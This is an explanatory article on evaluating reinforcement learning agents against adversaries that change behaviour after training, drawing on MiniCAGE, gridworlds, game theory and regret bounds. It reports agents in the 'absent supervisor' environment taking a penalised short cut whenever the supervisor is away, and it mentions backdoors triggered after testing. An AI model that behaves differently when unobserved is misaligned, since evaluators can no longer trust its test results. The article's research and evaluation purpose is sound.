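# Adversaries that change behaviour between training and deployment, and how to evaluate reinforcement learning agents against them

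## Training, testing and the adversary in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a way of building software that makes a series of decisions. The software acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Developers use reinforcement learning for board games, video games and robots, and also for computer security, where an adversary wants the software to fail.

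In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to defend a small company network. The network ran in MiniCAGE, a fast simulator based on a public network-defence challenge and described in *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024). During training the intruder was always B-line, a script that heads for the critical server as directly as it can. The defender's results against B-line alone would have given good reason to release it. The researchers then tested the same defender, unchanged, against a second script, Meander, which has the same target but tries to take over the whole network on the way, and it did far worse.

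### Agents, rewards and opponents

The agent is the program that makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside it that it interacts with. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the central idea as specifying the outcome a designer wants and leaving the behaviour open. The designer specifies that outcome through the reward. To get a robot out of a maze quickly, for example, a designer can subtract one point for every time step (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). The return is the total reward over one episode, which is a single run from start to finish. Many set-ups discount later rewards, so that a point now counts for more than a point ten steps later. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

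The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, illustrates the model with a slippery corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell pays 1, and each step of delay multiplies the value of that reward by 0.9. Write V for the expected return from the middle cell. The agent either gets its 1 at once or finds itself back in the same position one step later:

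V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V

This gives a V of about 0.98.

Suppose the floor is dry, but a second player holds the agent back on one step in five. This is a two-player Markov game, in which the next state depends on what both players do and each player has its own reward. Nothing changes from the agent's side, since the probabilities and the 0.98 are the same as on the slippery floor.

The same move works for any opponent whose behaviour depends only on the current state. If the opponent picks action b in state s with probability π(b | s), the agent can average over the opponent's choices and treat the result as a fact about the world:

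T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

Here T gives the chance of reaching state s′ when the agent plays a and the opponent plays b, and T′ gives the chance as the agent experiences it. Garrido-Merchán shows that the agent then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and that the best policy in it is a best response to that particular opponent. The same policy is not guaranteed to be a best response to a different opponent. If the player in the corridor starts to hold the agent back nine times in ten, V falls to about 0.53, and if it always holds the agent back, V is zero, although the agent's policy has not changed. Garrido-Merchán points out that a return describes a pair of policies rather than either policy separately.

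Here, an adversary is any part of the agent's environment whose behaviour works against the agent's return. Examples include an opponent in a game, an intruder on a network and a simulator that somebody has tampered with.

### Training, testing and deployment

An agent goes through training, testing and deployment. During training, its policy changes. In testing, the developers run the trained policy and record its returns. In deployment, the agent does the job they built it for. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

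Papers on attacks often use "test time" for everything that comes after training. For example, *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines test-time attacks as attacks that occur during deployment. This usage can mislead somebody who has to decide whether to release an agent, for whom the trial before release and the use after it are very different things.

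### How an adversary can switch

The simplest switch replaces one fixed attacker with another. A fixed attacker, such as B-line or Meander, follows a strategy set before the agent's training began and does not respond to the agent. The switch need not be deliberate, since a different group of criminals may turn up with different habits. Even so, it is common to assume that the attacker will stay the same. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to security. They judged that 23 failed to deal with changing conditions in their task and that 13 more dealt with only some of them. The most frequent omission was the behaviour of other actors, such as an attacker that the paper assumed to be fixed. They warn that static evaluation can give "a false sense of robustness".

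An adaptive attacker is more dangerous because someone builds or adjusts it to target the particular agent in use. Freezing the agent's policy makes this easier. Gleave and colleagues observe that the attacker can treat a victim with a fixed policy as part of the environment, just as the agent treated its opponent during training, which leaves a single-player learning problem. In their set-up, the attacker has no access to the inside of the victim's network and only needs to play against the victim and observe its actions.

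An adversary can also plan the switch before the agent is finished. An intruder who knows that a defender is being tested might attack crudely during the test and save a better method for later. An adversary who can influence training can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that the agent shows only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe an attack of this kind as almost undetectable in testing until the trigger appears.

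### When the switch happens

If an adversary changes its behaviour between training and testing in a way that harms the agent, the test score tends to drop, and the developers can decide not to deploy the agent. If the same change happens between testing and deployment, the test score stays high because it was measured, correctly, against behaviour that the agent no longer faces.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of test environments, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. One of them, lava world, visibly changes between training and testing. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into a lake of lava. It gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent trains on a single layout. For the test, the researchers shift the bridge across the lava by one cell, up or down at random.

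Rainbow and A2C, two leading algorithms of the time, each trained for a million steps. Their average returns in the shifted layout were −72.5 and −78.5, whereas an agent that crossed in a dozen steps would have scored close to 40. Some of the trained agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) report in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* that the agents had learned to avoid the lava during training, so a test on the original layout would have shown a competent policy.

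Lava world has no adversary, because its bridge moves at random, regardless of what the agent has learned. An adversary would move the bridge to where the policy performs worst, and would have some control over the timing. An adaptive attacker adapts to the finished policy, so it usually appears after the test, unless the evaluators build one themselves. An adversary that plans ahead has good reason to wait until the test is over. Of these changes, only the replacement of one fixed attacker by another is equally likely to happen before or after the test.

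Much of what an evaluator can do is make the adversary switch behaviour during the test instead of after deployment. This helps only with the switches somebody thought to try. Leike and colleagues note that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

### Why one policy cannot suit every adversary

A single policy often cannot do as well as possible whoever it faces. Another of the 2017 environments, friend or foe, shows why. The agent starts each episode in one of three rooms. Each room has two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In the green room a friend chooses the box, in the red room a foe chooses it, and in the white room it is chosen at random. Friend and foe are both short programs that predict the agent's next choice from its past choices. The friend puts the reward in the box the agent is most likely to open, and the foe puts it in the box the agent is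 least likely to open.

Suppose that the agent opens box A with a fixed probability p of at least one half, and that both programs have had time to learn p. The friend puts the reward in A, so the agent finds it with probability p, and the best choice of p is 1. The foe puts the reward in B, so the agent finds it with probability 1 − p, and the best choice of p is one half. In the white room, where the reward is placed by chance, let q be the probability that it is in box A.

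| Policy | Friend's room | Chance room | Foe's room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open box A | 1 | q | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The entries are the agent's long-run chances of finding the reward. If developers trained a policy with the friend and then froze it, it would go from nearly always finding the reward to nearly never finding it when the foe took over. The coin-tosser does equally well with either, but with the friend it gets only half the reward available. An agent that could recognise the room could use a separate policy in each one, but outside a gridworld a foe is unlikely to be marked as clearly as it is by the red room.

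The result concerns policies and does not carry over to learning algorithms. Leike and colleagues trained their agents in each room separately, and A2C came close to the best achievable return in all three. Rainbow had trouble with the foe. Its training schedule mixes in random moves to make the agent explore, and the agent came to depend on them. It pushed against a wall until a random move carried it to one box or the other, which worked reasonably well until the schedule had cut the random moves to about 1% of steps. A frozen policy cannot learn afresh in each room as these agents did.

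### When the tested system is the one that changes

In the reverse case, the environment stays the same and the system under test behaves differently once the test is over. In the best-known example, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The companies sold about 590,000 of them in the United States. The agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the signals the software used to detect a test, including steering wheel position, speed and barometric pressure.

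Leike and colleagues give this scandal as a real-world example of the problem modelled in a third grid environment, absent supervisor. The agent can take a short cut to its goal by stepping on a yellow tile, but it loses 30 points for doing so only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can observe whether it is there. The designers wanted the agent to take the long way round every time, and they kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that deducted 30 points whenever it stepped on the tile. Both algorithms learned to use the short cut whenever the supervisor was away.

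The two problems call for different remedies. A regulator who suspects that a car's software recognises the test can disguise the test or take the measurements on the road. The EPA added screening for such software to its checks a week after its first notice to Volkswagen. The network defender's developers needed a different intruder, and disguising the test would not have helped them because the defender's policy did not depend on whether it was being tested.

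Backdoors fall between the two. The agent's behaviour changes, much as the cars' did, but an adversary decides when to send the external signal that triggers the change. For an evaluator, the trigger is therefore part of the environment, and it may be absent during the test but present afterwards.

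## Why a high training score can say nothing about deployment

The deployment gap measures how much return an agent loses when the adversary it trained against gives way to the one it meets in use. Write V(π, μ) for the expected return of policy π against an adversary that follows strategy μ. Then:

deployment gap = V(π, training adversary) − V(π, deployment adversary)

Developers can estimate the training return as precisely as they like by running more episodes. But the deployment return depends on an adversary who may not have acted yet, and the definition doesn't require the two returns to be related.

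### A worked example

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out by hand. A win pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie pays nothing, so whatever one player gains the other loses. Suppose that the training opponent plays rock 80% of the time, paper 10% and scissors 10%. The learner's expected return per round is then:

- Paper: 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.7
- Rock: 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = 0
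- Scissors: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = −0.7

Any competent learning algorithm will learn to play paper every round. The developers freeze that policy and release it. In deployment the opponent plays scissors every time, so the agent gets −1 a round and the gap is 0.7 − (−1) = 1.7. Since −1 is the lowest possible return, no policy that scored 0.7 in training could have a larger gap.

A longer test against the training opponent would not have helped. Over 10,000 rounds, the average return from playing paper has a standard error of about 0.006, so the developers could have reported 0.70 with high confidence.

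The training score also ranks policies in the wrong order. An even mix, which plays each move a third of the time, averages zero against every opponent and so has no deployment gap. It scores well below paper in training but a full point a round higher in deployment, the same reversal as in the friend or foe environment.

### Weak opponents and opponents that pretend

The training opponent may play rock too often because its strategy is flawed, in which case it will probably keep doing so after training. Or it may be a pretender, which chooses its moves with the same probabilities for the N rounds of training and then switches to scissors.

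At each point in any possible record of those N rounds, the weak opponent and the pretender have the same chance of making the recorded move, and the learner's own moves depend only on the record so far. Multiplying these chances gives the whole record the same probability against either opponent. Any detector that classifies the opponent from the record will therefore flag both kinds equally often. If it flags 90% of pretenders, it also flags 90% of weak opponents.

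If somebody starts out thinking that the opponent is a pretender with probability q, the training record gives no reason to change q, but the right decision depends on q. Keeping paper earns 0.7 a round from a weak opponent and loses 1 to a pretender, an average of 0.7 − 1.7q. This beats the even mix only if q is below about 0.41. Two operators with different values of q could therefore watch the same million rounds and reasonably make opposite decisions. Only information from outside the record can resolve their disagreement, such as who the opponent is, what it stands to gain and how it has behaved elsewhere.

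A clumsy pretender might leave traces, for instance by playing too regular a pattern. A competent one needs only a random number generator.

In longer games, an agent can go wrong in this way even if the opponent never changes its strategy. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, tested a poker program that played the first 1,000 hands close to an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone) while recording the opponent's habits. It then began to exploit those habits. Against AlwaysRaise, a script that always raises, the program's win rate fell for several hundred hands after this change before it recovered.

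Near-equilibrium play had rarely led to a series of raises on the last card, so the program had hardly any record of what AlwaysRaise did there. It defaulted to assuming that AlwaysRaise would fold weak hands, as an equilibrium player would. On hand 1,006, the program kept raising with a very poor hand, and AlwaysRaise raised back. A deceptive opponent could keep its strongest play for situations that training seldom reaches.

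### What pretending costs

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the pretender gives up 0.7 in each of N training rounds and wins 1 in each of M deployment rounds. Its total gain is:

M − 0.7N

After 1,000 training rounds, the opponent needs 700 deployment rounds to recover its losses. The formula overstates those losses a little, because the learner does not play paper from the first round. The opponent can also lose less while pretending. If it plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, paper is still the learner's best move but earns only 0.1 a round. If the learner detects this small bias and settles on paper, the opponent loses at most 100 over 1,000 rounds, and the deployment gap is 1.1, even though the training score would not have looked suspiciously high.

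If the training rounds carry no stakes, the 0.7N term disappears and the opponent loses nothing by pretending. This is common, because points lost in a simulator or a practice match usually don't matter to the opponent. In poker for money, a pretender loses real money while it misleads the agent. An evaluator who knows that the opponent took real losses and will not play long enough to recover them has a sound reason to lower q. The same losing streak in a trial without stakes does not justify lowering it.

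### The get-taught-and-exploited problem

Ganzfried and Sandholm describe an opponent that plays one strategy for a while to trick an exploiter, then exploits the exploiter. They call this the "get-taught-and-exploited problem" and credit it to Sandholm (2007), in *Perspectives on multiagent learning*.

*Playing is believing* (Chang and Kaelbling, 2001) describes a program that used this trick against a learning opponent before the trick had its name. The game was matching pennies, in which each player picks heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. The opponent was a policy hill-climber, which shifts its probabilities in small steps towards whichever move has been doing best. The program estimated the opponent's current policy and learning speed from the last 5,000 rounds. It played a decoy policy until the opponent favoured one move, switched at once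 to the winning reply, and built up winnings while the opponent slowly adjusted, then repeated the cycle.

Chang and Kaelbling calculated that, with perfect knowledge of the victim, their program would win three times as much in each cycle as it gave up, an average of 1/6 a round. Using estimates instead, it won an average of 0.08 a round, compared with zero for equilibrium play. The victim kept learning throughout, so policies that are still learning can be exploited this way as well as frozen ones.

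A player that tries to protect itself by gambling only with past winnings can still lose on average. Ganzfried and Sandholm consider a player who is 50 dollars up after 50 rounds of a fair game and risks at most a dollar a round for the next 50, and so seems unable to end up behind. But the opponent may have been playing an equilibrium all along, in which case the 50 dollars were luck. In rock-paper-scissors, the cautious player must choose evenly among the three moves until it has winnings, and this mix averages zero against every opponent. When luck puts it ahead, it departs from the mix. An opponent that knows the player's method can exploit those departures and break even on average in the other rounds, so the player's expected total is below zero.

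Ganzfried and Sandholm state the impossibility too broadly, for all two-player zero-sum games. In some games, an opponent can make mistakes that give up value even against an equilibrium strategy, and a player can safely risk what it gains from them. No such mistakes are possible in rock-paper-scissors.

Ganzfried and Sandholm accept that their poker program may lose heavily to a strong opponent. There is a good reason to accept some risk, because the program won 1.39 small bets a hand from AlwaysRaise, while the near-equilibrium strategy alone won 0.79.

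Not knowing a game's rules can do less harm than not knowing the opponent's future strategy. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *BL-WoLF*, study a learner that does not know the rules of its game, facing an opponent that knows both the rules and the learner's method. They count the learner's losses while it learns rather than the rounds it takes, because an opponent might let it learn quickly if it could do great damage in the meantime. In one of their games, both players pick a number between 1 and n, and the one closer to a hidden target wins. A learner that always picks the middle of the remaining range halves the range with every loss, so with n = 1,000 it knows the target after at most ten losses. This works because the target is fixed. Earlier rounds need not narrow down the opponent's future strategy, because the opponent can change it.

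### External regret and policy regret

In online learning, a learner acts and updates round after round. It is evaluated by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Against an adversary that reacts, the measured regret depends on how those hypothetical earnings are calculated.

Let a_t be the learner's move in round t, and let u_t be the payoff in that round, which may depend on every move so far. If the learner chooses at random, the sums below are expected values.

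external regret = max_a Σ_t u_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}, a) − Σ_t u_t(a_1, …, a_t)

policy regret = max_a Σ_t u_t(a, …, a) − Σ_t u_t(a_1, …, a_t)

External regret replaces only the learner's current move and keeps the history fixed, while policy regret replaces the whole history, so the adversary's reactions change too. The two agree if the adversary is oblivious, meaning it ignores the learner's moves. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* because, when the adversary is adaptive, the external benchmark describes an impossible situation in which the adversary reacts to one sequence of moves while the learner plays another.

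The rock-paper-scissors example shows how far apart training and deployment scores can be. Suppose each phase lasts 1,000 rounds, and in deployment the opponent plays whatever beats the frozen policy. A learner that always plays paper scores 700 in training and −1,000 in deployment, for a total of −300. The table compares this policy with other fixed policies, including the even mix.

| Fixed policy | Total if the opponent's moves stay as they were | Total if the opponent responds to the policy |
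|---|---|---|
| Paper | −300 | −300 |
| Rock | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| Scissors | −700 | −1,700 |
| Even mix | 0 | 0 |

External regret is 1,300, with rock as the best alternative. But playing rock would have left the agent 700 points worse off, because the opponent would have answered with paper. Policy regret is 300, and the better policy is the even mix. If the comparison had covered only the three single moves, policy regret would have been zero, because paper was the least bad of them. Low policy regret therefore means only that no policy in the comparison would have done much better.

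External regret can also overstate how well a learner is doing. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that responds to one particular move by making every move lose in the next round. A learner that keeps playing this move loses almost every round, but any other move would also have lost on the same history, so the learner's external regret stops growing.

Sometimes a learner cannot keep both external regret and policy regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the payoff for each move depends on the learner's previous two moves. If those two were the same, repeating the move pays 1/2 and changing it pays 1. If they were different, any next move pays nothing. A learner that always repeats one move earns 1/2 a round, and no sequence does better in the long run. Yet its external regret grows by 1/2 a round, because changing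 its move in any single round would have paid 1. After the opening rounds, a learner that alternates between two moves earns nothing, but its external regret stops growing.

The same paper shows that, in less hostile settings, both players keep policy regret low if both use algorithms that keep external regret low and are stable, meaning that changing the other side's last few moves barely changes their choices. An adversary that waits for the developers to freeze a policy and then changes abruptly is not stable in this sense, so this result does not cover it.

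### Why no learner can guarantee low policy regret

A learner succeeds, by the usual standard, if its regret is sublinear, which means that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds T grows. The 2012 paper by Arora and colleagues proves that no algorithm can guarantee this for policy regret if the adversary can remember everything. The proof builds an adversary to suit whatever algorithm the learner uses:

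1. Before play starts, the adversary examines the algorithm and finds a move y that it might make in the first round. Call the probability of that move p. With three moves to choose from, the likeliest has a p of at least 1/3.
2. The first round costs the learner nothing.
3. If the learner opened with y, it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does. If it opened with anything else, it never loses.
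4. The learner's expected loss is therefore about pT, whereas a fixed policy of playing some other move would have lost nothing. Policy regret grows in proportion to T.

External regret is zero throughout because all moves in each round have the same loss. The learner cannot undo its first move, even if it later infers exactly what happened.

Unlike an opponent in rock-paper-scissors, this adversary can set the payoffs freely. The theorem rules out a guarantee against every possible adversary, but it does not imply that a typical one can inflict such losses. Still, releasing a frozen policy looks much like the fatal first move, because the developers commit once and the adversary can respond for as long as the policy stays in use.

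An adversary can also do lasting harm without a single decisive move. EXP3 is a standard algorithm that assigns a probability to each available move and adjusts it as losses come in. Arora and colleagues consider an adversary that runs the same calculations and sets the loss from each move equal to the probability EXP3 currently gives it. EXP3 moves towards giving every move equal probability and keeps losing at a constant rate. If the player had instead repeated any one move for ever, its average loss would have shrunk to zero.

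The learner can do better if the adversary reacts only to the last m moves. Arora and colleagues have the learner hold each move for a block of rounds longer than m and update only on the block's average loss. The first m rounds of a block may still reflect the previous move, but the rest show how the adversary responds to the current one. For a choice among a fixed number of moves, an algorithm with external regret of order √T then has policy regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, leaving constants aside, the average policy regret is 0.01 a round, compared with 0.001 for external regret. This doesn't help a frozen policy, because the learner has to keep learning to benefit.

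### Adaptive adversaries in Markov games

Reinforcement learning agents choose policies, not single moves, and each episode passes through many states. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, carry policy regret over to this setting. In episode t the learner uses policy π_t, and the adversary replies with a policy f_t(π_1, …, π_t), which may depend on every policy so far, including the current one. Over T episodes:

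policy regret = max_π Σ_t [V(π, f_t(π, …, π)) − V(π_t, f_t(π_1, …, π_t))]

With unlimited memory, the adversary can again punish the learner's first choice for ever, so policy regret can grow in proportion to T.

A learner can fail even against an adversary with no memory if the adversary is non-stationary, meaning that its rule for choosing a policy changes from episode to episode. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that this can happen even when the adversary ignores the learner and only switches among L policies of its own. In their construction, policy regret grows at least in proportion to √(T(SA/L)^L), where A is the number of actions open to the learner and S sets the size of the game. If S = L = 20 and A = 3, the game has 80 states, and the factor (SA/L)^L is 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. The number of episodes the learner needs grows in proportion to this factor.

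Requiring the adversary to follow one fixed rule and react only to the current policy is not enough either, because the rule can be arbitrary. In another construction, the adversary lets the learner earn a reward only when it plays one secret policy. The learner has to try policies like combinations on a lock, with no hint of whether the last attempt was close. A game with four states, three actions and five steps per episode has 3^(4×5) deterministic policies, the same 3.5 billion.

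Learning becomes practical once the adversary is also consistent, meaning that it responds the same way in a given state and step to any two learner policies that act the same there. The learner then needs to learn only one response for each combination of step, state and action, or 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 in the small game, instead of one for each whole policy. For adversaries that are stationary, consistent and have bounded memory, Nguyen-Tang and Arora give algorithms whose policy regret grows roughly as √T. These algorithms estimate the adversary's responses from its observed actions and favour policies that might still turn out well. If the adversary's memory extends beyond the current episode, the learner must also change policy rarely, because after each change the adversary keeps reacting to the old policy for a while.

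In the small game, if the adversary also has three actions, the guarantee for the shortest memory still allows an average shortfall of about 0.6 per episode after a million episodes, where returns run from 0 to 5. This figure leaves out constants and logarithms. The algorithms must also search the entire set of policies, which Nguyen-Tang and Arora acknowledge is exponentially large.

They defend consistency as natural for an opponent that pursues its own interests rather than simply trying to cause harm, which is plausible for a trading partner or a taxpayer. But this defence does not help with a pretender, which violates another of the conditions. A pretender that switches on a set date does not follow a stationary rule, and one that waits until the learner's policy has stopped changing needs a memory long enough to notice.

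### Is this only distribution shift?

As defined, the deployment gap is just distribution shift, the machine-learning term for data in use differing from data in training. The gap is a difference between two expected returns, and intentions play no part in the definition. When the network-defence test switched from B-line to Meander, this was ordinary distribution shift, because neither script took the defender into account.

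An adaptive adversary differs from ordinary shift because it chooses the shift after seeing what the agent learned. Suppose the deployment opponent in rock-paper-scissors settles on one of the three moves at random. Paper then wins, ties or loses with equal probability and averages zero, so the expected gap is 0.7. If the opponent has watched the agent, it picks scissors instead, so the agent scores −1 and the gap is 1.7. Under ordinary shift, we estimate V(π, μ′) for some new strategy μ′ that does not depend on π. Against an adaptive adversary, we need the minimum of V(π, μ) over every strategy μ the adversary can use, and the strategy that achieves this minimum can change when π does.

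This undermines the usual remedy of collecting fresh data and retraining. If the developers retrain against scissors, the agent learns to play rock and its training score rises from 0.7 to a perfect 1. The opponent then switches to paper, and the gap grows to 2.

An adversary also changes how much a rare fault matters. If a policy fails in one situation in a thousand, and situations arise by chance, the fault may be tolerable. But an adversary that finds that situation and can bring it about will do so every time.

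The adversary need not be malicious. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) uses the game of Chicken, in which each player can yield or stand firm. If both yield, each gets 0.5. If only one yields, that player gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. If both stand firm, neither gets anything. An agent that learns the best response to whatever it meets will yield to a player that always stands firm. A player that knows this has an incentive to stand firm, so the agent's own learning algorithm leads it to collect data from a stubborn opponent. The agent then gets 0.25 a round, whereas taking turns yielding would have given both players an average of 0.625.

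A training score does carry some information about deployment if an outside limit restricts how much the adversary can change its behaviour. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors opponent can change at most 10% of its moves. The most damaging change replaces rock with scissors, which turns wins into losses and lowers the agent's average score per round by 0.2. An agent that scored 0.7 in training would still average at least 0.5 in deployment. In longer episodes the same limit gives less protection, because an early change can lead the agent into states it never saw in training.

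## Testing an agent against opponents it did not train with

If nothing limits how far an adversary can change, developers can still find out how an agent copes with particular changes by trying them. The procedure has four steps:

1. List every part of the environment that could be different after release.
2. Train one agent against each available attacker alone, and one more against a mixture of them.
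3. Freeze the agents and score each one against every attacker, including those it never met in training.
4. Put the scores in a table with a row for each agent and a column for each attacker.

Besides the attacker, the tests should vary who moves first, how the network is laid out, how often an intrusion goes unnoticed, and even details that look harmless. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that many network-defence agents treat the network as a fixed list of computers. Merely renumbering the computers can make such an agent perform no better than one that acts at random.

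### The MiniCAGE results

McFadden and colleagues built a table of this kind for the two MiniCAGE intruders, B-line and Meander. The simulated network has 13 computers in three zones, with the critical server in the innermost. According to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), firewalls force an intruder to work inwards zone by zone, and B-line starts with partial knowledge of the network.

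The defender can inspect a computer, set up a decoy, remove an intruder who has not yet gained full control, or restore a computer to a clean state. Its score is a sum of penalties, so the best possible score is 0. It loses 0.1 points for each compromised user machine, 1 for each compromised enterprise machine and 10 each time the intruder disrupts the critical server. It also loses 1 point each time it restores a computer, because restoring interrupts legitimate work.

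| Trained against | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
| Mixture | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. If Meander replaced B-line after release, the agent trained on B-line would have a deployment gap of 85.1 points.

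### A harder attacker or the wrong training?

Training on B-line did not necessarily cost the agent all of those 85.1 points. Meander may simply be harder to stop, in which case any defender would do worse against it. A specialist, meaning an agent trained on Meander from the start, provides a baseline. Write π_B and π_M for the agents trained on B-line and Meander, and B and M for the two attackers:

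V(π_B, B) − V(π_B, M) = [V(π_B, B) − V(π_M, M)] + [V(π_M, M) − V(π_B, M)]

85.1 = 42.0 + 43.1

So 42.0 points of the fall come from Meander being the harder attacker and 43.1 from training on the wrong one.

Against B-line, the Meander agent scores −79.0, which is 60 points below the B-line specialist's −19.0. Its own score falls only 18 points, from −61.0 against Meander, a much smaller drop than the B-line agent's. But B-line is the easier attacker, and an agent with the right training would have gained 42 points from the switch. An evaluator who compared only the two drops would conclude that the Meander agent copes better with an unfamiliar attacker, when it falls further short of the specialist.

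The same calculation gives a very different result for turn order. In the original version of MiniCAGE, the defender acts before the intruder at each step. An agent trained this way scored −17.2, but its score fell to −72.7 when McFadden and colleagues let the intruder act first. An agent trained with the intruder acting first scored −15.8 under that order, so the new order is no harder in itself, and the whole 55.5-point drop comes from training on the other order. The agent trained with the intruder acting first lost much less when the order was reversed, falling to −21.0.

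In another of their experiments, performance fell mostly because the test task was harder. The agent was an attacker looking for inputs that trick a website into running database commands. An agent trained only on sites that don't filter their input found 88.7% of the vulnerabilities on such sites, but 29.8% on sites that do. An agent trained on both kinds found only 41.1% on the filtered sites. With the second agent as the baseline, 47.6 percentage points of the 58.9-point fall reflect the harder task and 11.3 reflect narrow training. The 11.3-point figure is uncertain because the two agents' confidence intervals overlap.

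These splits depend on how good the baseline agent is. The Meander specialist's score could plausibly lie between −74.7 and −47.3, and that uncertainty alone means the loss from the wrong training could be anything from about 29 points to about 57. A specialist may also fail to learn its task well, so a safer baseline is the best score that any agent achieves in the column, whatever it trained on.

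### The best agent depends on the test

The B-line agent is clearly the best of the three against B-line alone. On the mixed test, the mixed agent leads it by 1.2 points (−60.2 against −61.4), and the mixed agent's confidence interval lies entirely inside the B-line agent's, although McFadden and colleagues write that the mixed agent outperforms both specialists on this test. Ranked by the worst result in each row, the Meander agent (−79.0) and the mixed agent (−79.2) tie, and the B-line agent comes last. When there are many attackers, tail measures, which average over the worst few results, can give yet another order.

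The choice also depends on how often each attacker appears. If w is the share of attacks that come from B-line, the B-line agent averages −19.0w − 104.1(1 − w), and the other agents' averages can be calculated the same way from the scores in their rows. On these figures, the B-line agent has the highest average if w is above about 0.54, the Meander agent if w is below about 0.32, and the mixed agent in between. A company might estimate w from its records of past intrusions. But if an attacker can study the defender and choose between the two scripts, past frequencies don't predict its choice, and the relevant figure is the worst result in each agent's row.

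Training on a mixture does not always give the most robust agent. In the turn-order experiment, the agent trained on a random mix of orders scored −28.4 when the intruder went first and −19.9 when the defender did. The agent trained only with the intruder first scored −15.8 and −21.0, which is far better in the first case and about level in the second.

The MiniCAGE table also has no held-out score for the mixed agent, because that agent trained against both attackers. To measure how well mixture training prepares an agent for an unfamiliar attacker, an evaluator needs at least one more attacker and can then leave out each in turn. With five attackers, the evaluator would train five specialists, one agent on the full mixture and five agents on mixtures of four, or 11 kinds of agent. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs of each kind, and preferably 20 or more. Five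 runs of each would make 55 in total.

A full test would also change the attacker and the turn order together. McFadden and colleagues kept the defender moving first when they switched attackers, so their table includes no estimate of how an agent performs when both change.

### Noise in the scores

Five training runs are justified because scores on these benchmarks vary a great deal. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audits a successor to the challenge behind MiniCAGE, in which a team of agents defends a larger network. It examines two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. The standard evaluation fixes the random numbers that drive the network but not those the policy uses to pick its actions. As a result, KEEP's average over 100 episodes had a standard error of about 6.3 points, and the scores of identical policies could differ by up to 14.9 points.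 Only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the challenge's leaderboard.

Retraining made a larger difference. Rice and colleagues fixed faults in KEEP's training code and trained KEEP from scratch three times, and the resulting agents scored between −316.72 and −189.97. If each row of a table reports only one trained agent, an evaluator could easily mistake a lucky training run for robustness.

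Other differences are far too large to be noise. Rice and colleagues wrote a new attacker, Wrecker, which has the same actions as the standard one but takes control of machines faster, returns to those it already holds and spends more of its time doing damage. Against Wrecker, KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65 and H-MARL Expert's from −136.43 to −842.76. Wrecker was designed to be harsher, so part of each fall is probably because Wrecker is harder to defend against. Estimating that part would require a defender trained against Wrecker from the start.

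### How often researchers test for change

The survey by McFadden and colleagues suggests that many published security agents have not been tested against opponents they did not train with. From 1,603 papers, they selected 66, published between 2018 and 2025, by academic impact and topic. Two reviewers assessed each paper for 11 common faults and found an average of 5.8 per paper.

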